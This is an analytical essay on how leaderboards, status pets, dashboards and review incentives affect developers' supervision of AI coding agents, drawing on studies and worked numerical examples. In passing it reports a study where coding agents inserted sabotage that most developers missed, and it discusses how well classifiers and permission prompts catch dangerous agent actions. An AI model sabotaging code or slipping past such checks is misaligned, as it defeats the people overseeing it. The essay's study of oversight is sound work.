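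Amazon had a leaderboard, KiroRank, that scored employees on their use of Kiro, its platform for developers. The company closed it on 29 May 2026 and told Fortune (2026) that it was a test version only some employees used. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had assured employees their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching the numbers.

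The evidence that people padded their usage is strong, because some of them admitted it. Amazon employees told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranking, one of them after managers said they weren't using AI enough. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about asking the AI questions that the documentation already answered, and having it build prototypes only to throw them away. The engineer was new to the company and didn't want to seem to use too little AI. Fear for one's job is a stronger motive than the fun of a game, and it would probably persist if the company removed the leaderboard but kept the statistics.

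There is far less evidence that careless code followed. The evidence is mainly the account of one Meta developer, who told Gergely that some serious outages had come from what looked like careless use of AI to generate code. Nobody has published a count of those outages or compared them with outages caused by people who ignored the ranking. The developer's account fits DORA's warning that such pressure makes developers more willing to accept poor code, but one person's impression isn't enough to confirm it.

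When people pad their ranking with throwaway prototypes, nobody has to review them. A ranking that makes people do more real work is a bigger concern for reviewers, because all of that work ends up in their queue.

Shopify's earlier leaderboard had a better reputation. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that the company had renamed it a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop competing. He checks in with the biggest spenders to learn what they are doing, and an automatic cutoff stops agents whose spending suddenly jumps. The cutoff has also exposed faults in the company's own systems. This account comes from the person in charge, but padding usage is plausibly less tempting when someone may ask to see the results.

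### Two hours of review

Suppose a developer can spend 120 minutes a day on careful reading. With 10 changes to review, each gets 12 minutes. If a leaderboard leads the developer to produce 20 changes, each gets 6. A streak that adds one small change a day has a much weaker effect, because each of the 11 changes still gets almost 11 minutes.

The effect on defects depends on how much the catch rate falls as reviews get shorter, which nobody has measured for coding agents. The times Dissanayake and colleagues recorded don't show this, because they include repairs. This example assumes that a 12-minute review catches 40% of silent defects, a 6-minute review catches 25%, and one change in ten contains such a defect.

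| | 10 changes a day | 20 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per change | 12 | 6 |
| Silent defects | 1 | 2 |
| Caught in review | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Missed | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Doubling the output multiplies the missed defects by 2.5. The larger number of changes accounts for a factor of 2, and shorter reviews account for the remaining factor of 1.25. If a better agent put a silent defect in one change in 25, rather than one in ten, the developer would again miss 0.6 a day. If better tests instead exposed half of the defects that used to be silent, the number missed would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 a day.

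The developer could also divide the time unequally. If five of the 20 changes affect payments or customer data, those five could get 20 minutes each, which leaves 80 seconds for each of the other 15. That might be better supervision than giving every change 12 minutes. The time limit therefore matters most when the changes are all fairly risky, when nobody can tell in advance which ones are, or when the tests are poor. It hardly matters if the added changes are throwaway prototypes, or if the developer makes time for them by cutting something other than review.

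### A company that doubled its output

Faros AI's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026) draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers and reports that, as AI use grew, bugs per developer rose by 54%, the median review time became five times as long, and 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. These are correlations with AI use in general, not with leaderboards, and Faros AI has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells software for measuring the effects of AI coding tools.

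The figures may also be less alarming than they seem, because developers also did more work. They completed 66% more epics (large pieces of work) and 34% more tasks, so bugs per epic would have fallen by about 7%, while bugs per task would have risen by about 15%. If the 31% is the increase in the number of unreviewed pull requests, and the total number of pull requests grew about as much, the share without review may not have changed.

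A more careful study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), found no sudden drop in quality at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly.

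The developers don't seem to have reached the target by cheating. Splitting their work into smaller pieces would have shrunk their pull requests, but the median one grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The target also seems to have had little direct effect. After accounting for each developer's start with AI, He and colleagues found a rise of only about 10% following the announcement. Most of the rest came as developers started using AI and then used it more, although the announcement prompted many of them to start. This suggests that a company could drop its targets and leaderboards, keep its agents, and still have far more code to review than before.

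The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This pattern is consistent with people having a fixed amount of attention for careful review.

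For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Based on the review shares, the number with a human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, so people did more reviewing in total. But the number that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

It is hard to tell from reverts whether this did any harm. For the web shop's faulty export to end in a revert, someone would have to notice that customers without telephone numbers were missing, trace the problem to that pull request, and decide to undo the change instead of fixing it. A silent defect may never be noticed, especially when fewer people read the code. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, but they can't tell from the data whether those bugs were old or new. They conclude that they can't rule out hidden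 defects or code that will be harder to maintain. The agents and automated reviewers may also have been good enough that the loss of human review didn't matter much.

Reviewers elsewhere seem to be under similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 78% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations, humans consistently reviewed around 80% of pull requests written without AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a minority of prolific users probably accounts for it.

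Among people who run fleets of agents, who would presumably top a token leaderboard, the share of pull requests that received a human review fell below 30%. However, it was only about 50% in early 2024, before they used agents, so this group was already atypical. The study also counts only reviews by someone other than the author, and some of these users may have read their agents' code themselves.

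### Prize draws and slot machines

A prize draw is supposed to keep people going because the next attempt might win. Few current features of coding agents work this way. Even /buddy didn't, since using Claude Code more could not produce a rarer pet. Some developers, however, think the agent itself works like a slot machine.

In *Just one more prompt*, the blogger bensadik argues that coding agents share the two features that make slot machines addictive, unpredictable rewards and fast repetition. A developer types a request, waits perhaps 30 seconds, and finds either a working feature or a mess. Agents have also removed the pauses that slow tests and tedious typing used to impose. The post describes people who sleep three hours a night. It also describes a developer who kept thinking a feature was one request away from completion and ended up with a pull request of 13,758 new lines, too many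 for anyone to review properly.

In *Agent Psychosis*, the programmer Armin Ronacher writes that he spent two months prompting Claude excessively and built many tools he hardly used. He also complains about pull requests that "took someone a minute to generate and take an hour to review." Both posts collect striking cases and can't show how common they are, but they describe how users can end up checking less even without points or badges.

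The comparison with slot machines is misleading in some respects. Casinos set the odds so that players lose money over time, and players can't improve them. An agent's results are uncertain because programming is difficult and the model makes mistakes. Its maker has good reason to reduce those mistakes, and users can also reduce them by planning the work well and writing tests. A gambler also knows at once whether a spin has won, but a developer whose export button produces a spreadsheet feels the same satisfaction whether or not 212 customers are missing from it, and has to interrupt that satisfaction to check.

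It isn't clear that unpredictable rewards keep people prompting. According to bensadik, the first hour of a project gives the most rewards, and when they become rarer, people open a new tab and start something else. That sounds more like a preference for frequent rewards than for unpredictable ones. Research on loot boxes, the virtual packs of random prizes sold in video games, doesn't clearly support the theory either. *From isolated openings to streaks* analyzed livestreams of people opening them. Once someone had started a run, they usually opened another box whatever they had just won, 87% of the time after a prize at one end of a four-level rarity scale and 85% at the other. But people who open boxes for an audience may have decided beforehand how many to open.

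Pricing, like game features, can push people to use an agent more. The post by bensadik describes subscribers who hurry to use up their monthly allowance because unused credit feels like waste, which is loss aversion without a streak. It adds that a low usage limit can help by forcing a break. A company that removed every game feature from its agent would still affect how long people use it through its pricing.

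A prize draw would nevertheless reward developers for hurrying, whereas the possibility that the agent made a mistake at least gives them a reason to check. Suppose a company gave each merged change a 1% chance of winning a rare pet. A developer who reviewed carefully and merged 12 changes a day would have about an 11% chance of winning that day, and a colleague who skimmed and merged 40 would have about 33%.

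## Whether a pet that shows an agent's status improves supervision

Usage rewards tend to give developers more work to review, while a status pet is supposed to help them keep up with it. To keep up, a developer has to notice that an agent needs attention, return to it, and inspect its work. A developer who sees the pet wave, opens the agent's window, reads "Done" and goes back to other work has not inspected what the agent did.

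The three states of a Codex pet differ in how far they take the user.

| State | Step it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Noticing, in that there is no need to return yet | Whether the agent is on the right track |
| Waiting for input | Noticing, and a reason to return | Whether the request is dangerous |
| Ready for review | Noticing, returning, and a reminder to inspect | Whether the changes are correct |

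None of these states depends on whether the work is correct, and "running" can also hide a problem. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents at once. Unexpected delays were one of the signs that made them step in, such as a deployment that should have taken two minutes but was still running after ten. A pet that only shows "running" would look the same throughout such a delay.

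### Noticing without watching

Watching an agent all the time is tedious and doesn't always work. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people, most of whom used agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But another said they missed the end of a run "all the time," even when watching for it. Eleven switched to other work while they waited. Pu and colleagues point out that switching gives people two things to monitor, because the agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment.

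Instead of watching the agent, a user can rely on a peripheral display, which sits at the edge of their attention. Maglio and Campbell (2000) write in *Tradeoffs in Displaying Peripheral Information* that the aim of such displays is to provide the most information with the least effect on the main task.

Programmers used such displays long before coding agents existed. A writer for StickyMinds describes a team that used a talking rabbit to announce the status of its builds, the automatic processes that combine everyone's code and, in many teams, test it. In *Build Notifications for Agile Software Development Teams*, Ablett (2007) tested a robot dog for the same purpose. When someone broke the build, the dog walked to that person's desk and barked. Ablett compared the dog with email and with a pair of lava lamps, green for a working build and red for a broken one.

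In the first trial, people did their own work and reported any signal they noticed. On a day with ten participants, Ablett switched the lamps six times. One person noticed one of the changes, when they came back into the room. Ablett sent the robot out twice, and each time eight of the ten noticed it, after an average of 3.3 minutes. The other two were out of the room.

That is a large difference, but it doesn't show that a dog is a better signal than a lamp, because the robot made noise and walked past people's desks, while cubicle walls hid the lamps from many participants. A lamp that moved and made noise might have worked just as well.

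Ablett then ran a three-week trial with a team of eight developers, who had email throughout, the lamps in the second week and the robot in the third. Four developers said email was the most effective way of notifying them, and two said the robot was. They liked email because it listed which tests had failed. The build broke only once in the robot's week, so they had little experience of using the robot.

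The robot dog also had an advantage over today's status pets. It moved when the build had failed, which is at least some evidence about the code, whereas a Codex pet changes when the agent stops. But one developer didn't take the robot's stillness as proof of a working build, because the scripts behind it could "die silently."

### Better awareness without better control

The best evidence on status displays for coding agents comes from a study of a plain dashboard called ParallelPilot. Long and colleagues had 16 developers complete two 20-minute sessions, each with six small programming tasks that they could divide among several agents. The developers had GitHub Copilot's usual tools in both sessions, and in one they also had ParallelPilot, which helped them plan the work, kept a log and showed each agent's status on a card. When an agent needed an answer, its card blinked yellow and displayed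 the question. Participants rated each session on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| I noticed when agents finished or needed me | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| I had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Switching sessions disrupted my focus | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| My interventions redirected the agent successfully | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| I felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |

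The first three differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. Nine participants saw no difference in how easily they could verify the agents' output, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier with the usual tools. So the tool helped people notice agents, but there was little evidence that it helped them judge or correct the work.

The study can't show whether participants inspected code less, because the tasks didn't require them to review any. The planning tool may also account for some of the improvement in awareness. But in interviews, one participant described "a tendency to just keep going forward" and said they were less likely to inspect the work deeply. The dashboard also made it less necessary to go from session to session to check on progress, which other participants said had helped them remember what each agent was doing.

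Participants also ran more agents with ParallelPilot (3.25 at the busiest moment, compared with 2.31) and finished more tasks (an average of 5.69, compared with 4.19). A good status display may therefore have some of the same effect as a leaderboard, because people who can keep track of more agents will start more of them.

Showing the content of an agent's work may help users inspect it more than showing the agent's status. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made during a run. In a study with 16 participants, it helped people notice things they had forgotten to specify. In the web shop, Sidecar might list "skip customers with no telephone number" while the user could still object. However, participants reported a higher mental workload with Sidecar, partly because they had to work out what its suggestions meant. A pet is attractive because it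 takes so little effort to follow, so adding this kind of information would make it less appealing.

### Interruptions and false alarms

A status pet that is easy to notice can also distract the user. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites findings that interruptions can fragment programmers' attention, especially when they are unrelated to the current task. Its system holds back suggestions when the developer is typing fast or making many corrections. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study of 65 people in which 90% preferred a coding assistant that took account of what they were doing, compared with 47% for a persistent version. A status pet could likewise wait for a pause in the user's typing before waving. A permission prompt can usually wait a minute, since the agent does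 nothing until it gets an answer.

False alarms are a harder problem. People respond less to an alarm that has often been false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. A status pet's signal that an agent is waiting is nearly always accurate, but it is nearly always a false alarm if the user takes it as a warning of danger. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so if five agents produce 60 prompts in a day, the user will approve about 58. That gives the user good reason to learn to press approve whenever the pet tilts its head.

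A pet could instead look alarmed only at dangerous commands, but false alarms are hard to avoid when danger is rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 89% of dangerous commands, as auto mode's classifier did in Anthropic's experiment, but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In 1,000 commands, it would raise about ten false alarms and usually catch the dangerous command, so about one alarm in 12 would be real. That is much better than one in 1,000, but a busy developer might still stop taking the alarms seriously.

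Even accurate warnings often fail. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. With explicit warnings on the screen, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and they reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. The lower figure suggests that the warnings helped some people, but if a written warning fails more than half the time, a pet that looks worried is unlikely to be enough.

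### Showing completion or showing access

Most status pets mark the moment when an agent finishes. Agent Buddy plays a short celebration, and its website promises that users will "never miss a done again." The site also invites users to look at the work, but the celebration could easily suggest that the agent succeeded. While the agent works, the character has focused eyes, orbiting dots and drifting binary digits, which look like effort and might add to that impression. Pu and colleagues cite research on the "labor illusion," in which visible signs of computation make people think better of the result, whatever its quality.

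ParallelPilot's completion card turns green but also prompts the user to inspect the result. A pet could give a similar prompt by holding out a sheet of paper instead of throwing confetti.

The source of the signal also matters. Agent Buddy responds to events that the agent's software reports, such as the start of a tool or a request for permission. In KrookedLilly's *HomunculAi*, a desktop avatar, the AI chooses the expression each time it checks in. Between check-ins the avatar keeps its last expression, though it dims after a while. A happy face may therefore show only the AI's own assessment of its work from several minutes earlier.

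Apocalypse Mascots, the monsters that Bianchi launched in November 2026, list what the agent has accessed under the caption "You have given it access to." The list can include "your shell" and "more of itself." An unexpected entry gives the developer something to ask about, and the list doesn't suggest that the work went well, as a celebration would.

The caption is slightly misleading, however, because the monster grows only when the agent uses its access. A user who wants to know what the agent could do next still has to look at the settings. The display may also soon stop showing anything new, since an agent can easily read files, edit them, run a command and look something up online in the first ten minutes of a routine task. After that, the display doesn't distinguish between running the tests and deleting the customer table, because "your shell" covers both.

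There is no known evidence that either design changes how well people supervise. Bianchi doesn't claim that the monsters do, and advertises that the first one, Yoggy, "does nothing." The completion signal is more useful for knowing when to return, while the access display is more useful for knowing what to ask about.

### Five agents and one directory

Suppose the web shop's developer has five agents running and is reading email. At 2:15 the fourth agent, which is tidying up the project, asks to delete a directory called "exports." The directory holds 300 old test files and the only copies of 40 customer reports.

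| Display | What appears | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Status pet | A tilted head, a question mark and the number 4 | Agent 4 needs an answer |
| Plain badge | "Agent 4: waiting" | Agent 4 needs an answer |
| Message | "Agent 4 wants to delete 'exports' (340 files). 40 have no other copy and cannot be recovered." | What the agent wants to do, and that part of it is irreversible |

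*Clipping Lists and Change Borders* (Matthews, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) draws a similar distinction between displays that show the most relevant content of a window and displays that only signal a change in it. The pet and the badge only signal a change, so the developer has to check the agent to find out what it needs.

Some mascots let the developer answer an agent's request without switching to the terminal. Roussel's *Masko Code* describes one that shows permission requests in a speech bubble. One keyboard shortcut approves the request, and another jumps to the right terminal, making it easier to look before approving. In a comment on hunted.space, the maker says the mascot grew into a "full agent supervisor," but with the approval shortcut, the user still has to judge whether each request should be approved.

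Of the three displays, only the message gives the developer a reason to refuse, provided it is accurate. If the agent writes the message, it may repeat its own mistake and call the directory "old test files." Ordinary software could count the files and check for other copies without relying on the agent's judgment, but only the developer knows whether anyone still needs the reports.

A developer can also approve a good message without thinking. *Thirty agents, one pair of eyes* (Cockayne, 2026) describes a homemade display for about thirty agents, built because the dozen lines that mattered kept scrolling off the screen. When an agent needs a decision, it has to give the options, the drawbacks of each, a recommendation and links to the evidence, which is far more than a pet provides. But the display also lets Cockayne press Merge on as many cards as he likes and leave the software to work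 through them.

The directory is safe while the agent waits, whichever display the developer uses. If the developer doesn't notice the pet until three o'clock, the only loss is 45 minutes of the agent's time. With auto-approval on and no classifier to stop it, the agent would delete the directory without asking, and the pet would show "running" the whole time. So the "waiting" signal mainly saves time, unless it also makes people less inclined to turn on auto-approval.

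### Separating the pet from the information

To find out what the character itself contributes, researchers would have to compare a pet with a plain indicator that shows the same information. Both should appear in the same place, change at the same moments, and have about the same amount of movement and sound. Otherwise those differences could explain any effect, which was also the problem with comparing the robot dog to the lamps. A third group with neither would show how much the information helps by itself.

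Suppose 50% of developers open the diff within ten minutes of the agent finishing when they have no indicator, 65% do so with a badge and 66% with a pet. Nearly all of the benefit would then come from showing the agent's status, which a badge can do without a pet. A pet might still be worth having if people left it on for months after they would have hidden a badge. But Ablett suspected that novelty accounted for some of the robot dog's popularity, and a pet's novelty could wear off too.

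## Whether rewarding users for checking makes them check better

A status pet can bring a developer back to an agent's work, but it gives them no reason to read it closely. Rewards for checking are meant to provide that reason. The coding agents described above don't offer such rewards, but other organizations have used badges, points and planted tests in inspection work. Their experience suggests that these incentives can change how much people inspect and how often they object, but that it is harder to improve people's judgment.

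### Stack Overflow's badges and tests

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and volunteers do much of the cleanup of bad posts. The company conceded in a blog post, *improved reviewing* (2011), that this work "can be boring." To make it more fun, the company created a review section and let experienced editors track their progress toward a new Reviewer badge.

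Some users approved everything as fast as they could click, to collect badges or to shorten the queue, and others on the site called them robo-reviewers. For about a month the queues had badges but no safeguard against this, and reviewers let through spam that some people voted up.

By late 2012, the site was mixing tests into the queues. A test might be a post that the site had already deleted as spam, a popular post that deserved approval, or a suggested edit with random words inserted by a program. Reviewers learned immediately whether they had passed, and those who failed repeatedly could lose the right to review for a few days or longer. A passed test counted toward the badge like any other review, but a failed one didn't.

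One experienced user reported in 2014 that almost all the badge hunters who encountered the tests either gave up or reformed, and that some returned from suspension as good reviewers. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the threat of suspension probably did more good than the badge.

Reviewers also learned to recognize the tests. In *Why are review audits so slow?*, a 2014 discussion on Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, a user pointed out that tests took longer to load than real items. A moderator conceded that someone could click through the queue until they noticed a delay "and then actually pay attention to that review." The next month, in *Should we game the audit system?*, the same user learned that passing tests never made up for failing one, and concluded that it was best to skip any test they recognized.

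Recognizing a test is harmless when a reviewer does it by opening the full post and finding that the site has already deleted it, because that is the checking the test is meant to encourage. A reviewer who recognizes a test because the page is slow hasn't read anything. The tests also annoyed some conscientious reviewers. One failed for pressing the Close button only to see why others wanted to close the question, and another gave up reviewing because the warnings seemed condescending.

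### Points for student code reviewers

The experiments closest to rewarding programmers for checking code involved students. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) summarizes one by Khandelwal and colleagues, in which 183 students each did five reviews of Python code with either a gamified tool or an ordinary one. The game elements did not affect the quality of the reviews, which the researchers judged by the usefulness of the comments and the faults students identified. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), the experiment also found no evidence that the gamified tools made students more interested. In a survey, though, participants thought the tools might help, so a company that only asked its developers whether they liked a checking game could easily overrate it.

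*Investigating Accuracy and Perceived Value of Feedback in Peer Code Review* describes a randomized study of 171 students that rewarded accurate and helpful reviews rather than just the number of reviews. Ratings of review quality did not differ significantly between the groups. In a later randomized study, *Gamification improves the quality of student peer code review*, students with the game elements wrote longer comments and tended to give more specific advice. A comment like "the export skips customers without a telephone number" is much easier to act on than "check the export." But a reviewer can write more about the same faults, so this result doesn't show that the students found more of them.

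Game elements have a better record of getting students to take part. *Level Up Peer Review in Education* (2025) cites a literature review in which 13 studies found a positive effect on enthusiasm and participation and five found a neutral one. *Improving Student Peer Code Review Using Gamification* (Indriasari, Luxton-Reilly and Denny, 2021) also aimed at participation, encouraging 178 students to submit more reviews and to do so early. Encouraging participation could help a company where nobody looks at a third of the changes, but it would do less for developers who already look at every change and still miss most of the silent defects.

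### Finding more errors or just objecting more

For a reviewer, flagging a defective change is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Flagging a sound change is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance. Rewarding hits can produce more of them, but reviewers may either get better at telling defective changes from sound ones or flag more changes of both kinds.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, 10 of them defective. The table compares a reviewer's results before the company introduces a reward with two possible results afterward. The last row is d′, the measure of discrimination from the experiment with the adviser SAM, calculated here from the shares of defective and sound changes that the reviewer flags.

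| | Before the reward | Flags more readily | Judges better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Misses | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms | 9 | 20 | 9 |
| Correct acceptances | 81 | 70 | 81 |
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A company that counted only hits would see the same improvement in both cases. In the middle column, though, the reviewer is no better than before at telling good changes from bad. Psychologists call this a shift in the reviewer's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before objecting.

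A badly chosen reward lets reviewers score well without reading the changes. If 10 of 100 changes are faulty, and flagging a faulty one earns 10 points while a false alarm carries no penalty, the best strategy is to flag all 100. Even with a one-point penalty for each false alarm, a reviewer who flags everything unread gains 10 points (10 × 10 − 90 × 1). With a two-point penalty, the same reviewer loses 80.

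Catching more defects can justify more false alarms. In the middle column, the reviewer catches two more defects and raises 11 more false alarms. If it takes ten minutes to establish that a flagged change is sound, the extra false alarms take up 55 minutes for each extra defect caught, which is worthwhile if a missed defect would be expensive.

People may also need encouragement to object, because they become reluctant to report things they rarely find. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter than when about half the displays contained a target. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, since smaller studies tended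 to report more extreme results. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that rare targets led to more misses without any change in false alarms, so a stricter criterion may not fully explain the misses.

Telling people after every item whether they were right was associated with a larger shift. Caruso and colleagues explain that when targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A pet that cheered each time a developer accepted a sound change might therefore make the developer less likely to object to the next change.

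### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners search X-ray images of baggage for bombs and guns that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback and lets the airport measure how many they catch. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

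*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), describes a similar system at the Transportation Security Administration. Managers check the scores monthly, and anyone below a secret target needs remedial training. The main incentive is to avoid retraining, so threat image projection is less like a game than Stack Overflow's badges are.

At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fictitious weapons. But when 51 of their colleagues rated 600 of the pictures containing these weapons, they judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The raters found 65% of the pictures of loose items in trays unrealistic, but only 8% of the pictures of bags. Screeners could therefore catch some fictitious weapons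 by looking for odd pictures, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think they would probably catch a smaller share of real weapons. The scores still have some value, because screeners who do well on them also do well on a separate test of threat detection.

A company that plants errors also has to use the results. GAO recommended that the Transportation Security Administration collect complete scores from its airports and analyze them nationally, and the agency agreed.

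Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted targets help people find the real ones. They simulated the screening system used in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each breast X-ray and a third settles disagreements. In their alternative, only one person did the first reading of each picture, and participants spent the time saved on extra pictures that always contained a target. This raised the share of pictures with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the planted targets and got feedback only on those.

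In the first experiment, people searched for a faint letter T. Planted targets led them to find more of the others, and there was weak evidence that they also got better at telling targets from non-targets. The second experiment used blurred disks, which resemble tumors more closely and are harder to tell from the background. People again found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

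The paper's participants were mostly undergraduates. In studies it cites of newly trained airport screeners and of specialists who examine cells for cancer, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback did improve discrimination. Silent defects seem more like the blurred disks than the letter T, since a line of code that leaves out some customers can look normal. If so, planting defects might make developers more suspicious of agents' code without making them much better at finding what is wrong with it.

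### Fish, money and attention

Another approach is to turn the inspection itself into a game. *Influence of game features on attention in adults* (Gallen, Schachtner and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 94 people did a dull attention task in two versions. In the plain version, they pressed a key when a white square appeared at the top of the screen and did nothing when it appeared at the bottom. In the game version, fishing lures replaced the squares. Players caught fish for correct responses and junk for false alarms, and competed for points while music played.

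For one group, about three-quarters of the squares or lures were targets, and the game made no difference on average. For the other group, only 22% were targets, and people were slower and less accurate in the game than in the plain version. Gallen and colleagues suggest that the game elements distracted people, and that frequent rewards may have made up for this in the first group. Supervising a reliable agent is more like the version with rare targets. Some people did benefit from the game, and younger adults, people with more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and people who respond more to rewards tended to gain more, at least on some measures.

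Benefits may also fade. *Measuring the Reliability of a Gamified Stroop Task* reports an experiment that added points and a progress bar to a test in which people respond to the color of a word's letters, while the word itself may name a different color. Participants in the game version were faster and made fewer errors in the first session, but not afterward.

Money can improve attention, but the effect depends on how people stand to lose it. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) gave 36 people $18 that they could lose in a task where scenes changed every 0.8 seconds. Participants had to press a key for each city but not for the occasional mountain. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed the key for a mountain. In the other, they lost the full $18 if they pressed it for a single marked mountain,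 which appeared after ten minutes.

Participants in both versions were more accurate overall than unpaid participants in an earlier study. Accuracy still declined over the ten minutes when people faced a series of small losses, but it declined less when they were waiting for the large one. By analogy, a reviewer might stay alert for longer if there could be one important planted error than if they earned a point for every diff. However, ten minutes is a short time, and few developers would enjoy a game in which they could lose everything through one mistake.

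A company could also award more points for the errors that reviewers see least often. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, asked people to look for three possible targets, one of which was much rarer than the others. Participants missed the rare target less often when it was worth seven points and the most common target was worth one than when all three were worth two, but they still missed it more often than the common ones. The two reward schemes came from separate experiments, and earlier studies disagree about whether rewards can overcome rarity. Still, the result gives some reason to award more points for a defect that deletes orders than for a misspelled label.

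### Losing interest in the task

A reward can do harm later if people come to see it as their only reason for doing a task, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. Users who lose interest in reviewing this way review less carefully than they did before the checking game started. If only the game's novelty had worn off, they would go back to reviewing as before.

Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, in *Free Hugs*, apply this worry to programmers, citing Alfie Kohn's book *Punished by Rewards* and writing that simple token rewards are "bound to fail" in the long run. They propose showing developers a summary of each working session, including the time they spent understanding code, along with a character that grows as their skills do. However, their prototype also includes token rewards in the form of points, trophies and badges. They had not yet tested whether the prototype improved anyone's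 work.

This risk is greater for developers who take an interest in reviewing agents' code than for those who already find it tedious and have little interest to lose. A developer who reads diffs closely out of professional pride might start to see it as something done for points, and might stop reading closely when the points end. This is a reason to be wary of a three-month trial with prizes, because any damage would appear only after the trial was over.

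### When careful reading pays

A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows when planted tests give a user enough reason to read carefully. Suppose a share *a* of the items are tests, and the user loses *L* points for each one missed. Careful reading raises the chance of catching a test from *q₀* to *q₁*, but takes effort that the user would give up *c* points per item to avoid.

A user who skims can expect to lose *a* × *L* × (1 − *q₀*) points per item. A careful reader loses *a* × *L* × (1 − *q₁*), plus the effort *c*. Careful reading therefore pays when

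*a* × *L* × (*q₁* − *q₀*) > *c*.

If 5% of items are tests, users lose 20 points for each test they miss, and careful reading raises the chance of catching a test from 30% to 80%, then careful reading saves a user 0.05 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.5 points per item on average. A user who would give up one point per item to avoid reading carefully will skim. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

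| Change | Gain per item | Cost per item | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | Skims |
| Tests are 10% of items | 1.00 | 1.00 | Could do either |
| A miss costs 50 points | 1.25 | 1.00 | Reads carefully |
| Skimming catches only 5% of tests | 0.75 | 1.00 | Skims |
| The agent points out the lines that matter most | 0.50 | 0.40 | Reads carefully |
| All the tests are in the riskiest fifth of items | 2.50 in that fifth, 0 elsewhere | 1.00 | Reads the risky items and skims the rest |

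Making the work easier to read has the fewest drawbacks of these options, since it needs neither more tests nor a harsher penalty. Putting all the tests in risky code changes directs attention to where it is most useful, but only until users learn that the other changes never contain tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the fictitious weapons in bags, where they look realistic, but leaving some in the trays so that screeners keep looking there.

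The calculation also changes if users can spot tests at a glance. When users lose 50 points for a miss, careful reading is worth the effort. But if they recognize half of the tests, as some did on Server Fault, only about 2.6% of the remaining items are tests, and the gain from reading those items carefully falls to about 0.64 points. The best strategy is then to read the obvious tests carefully and skim everything else.

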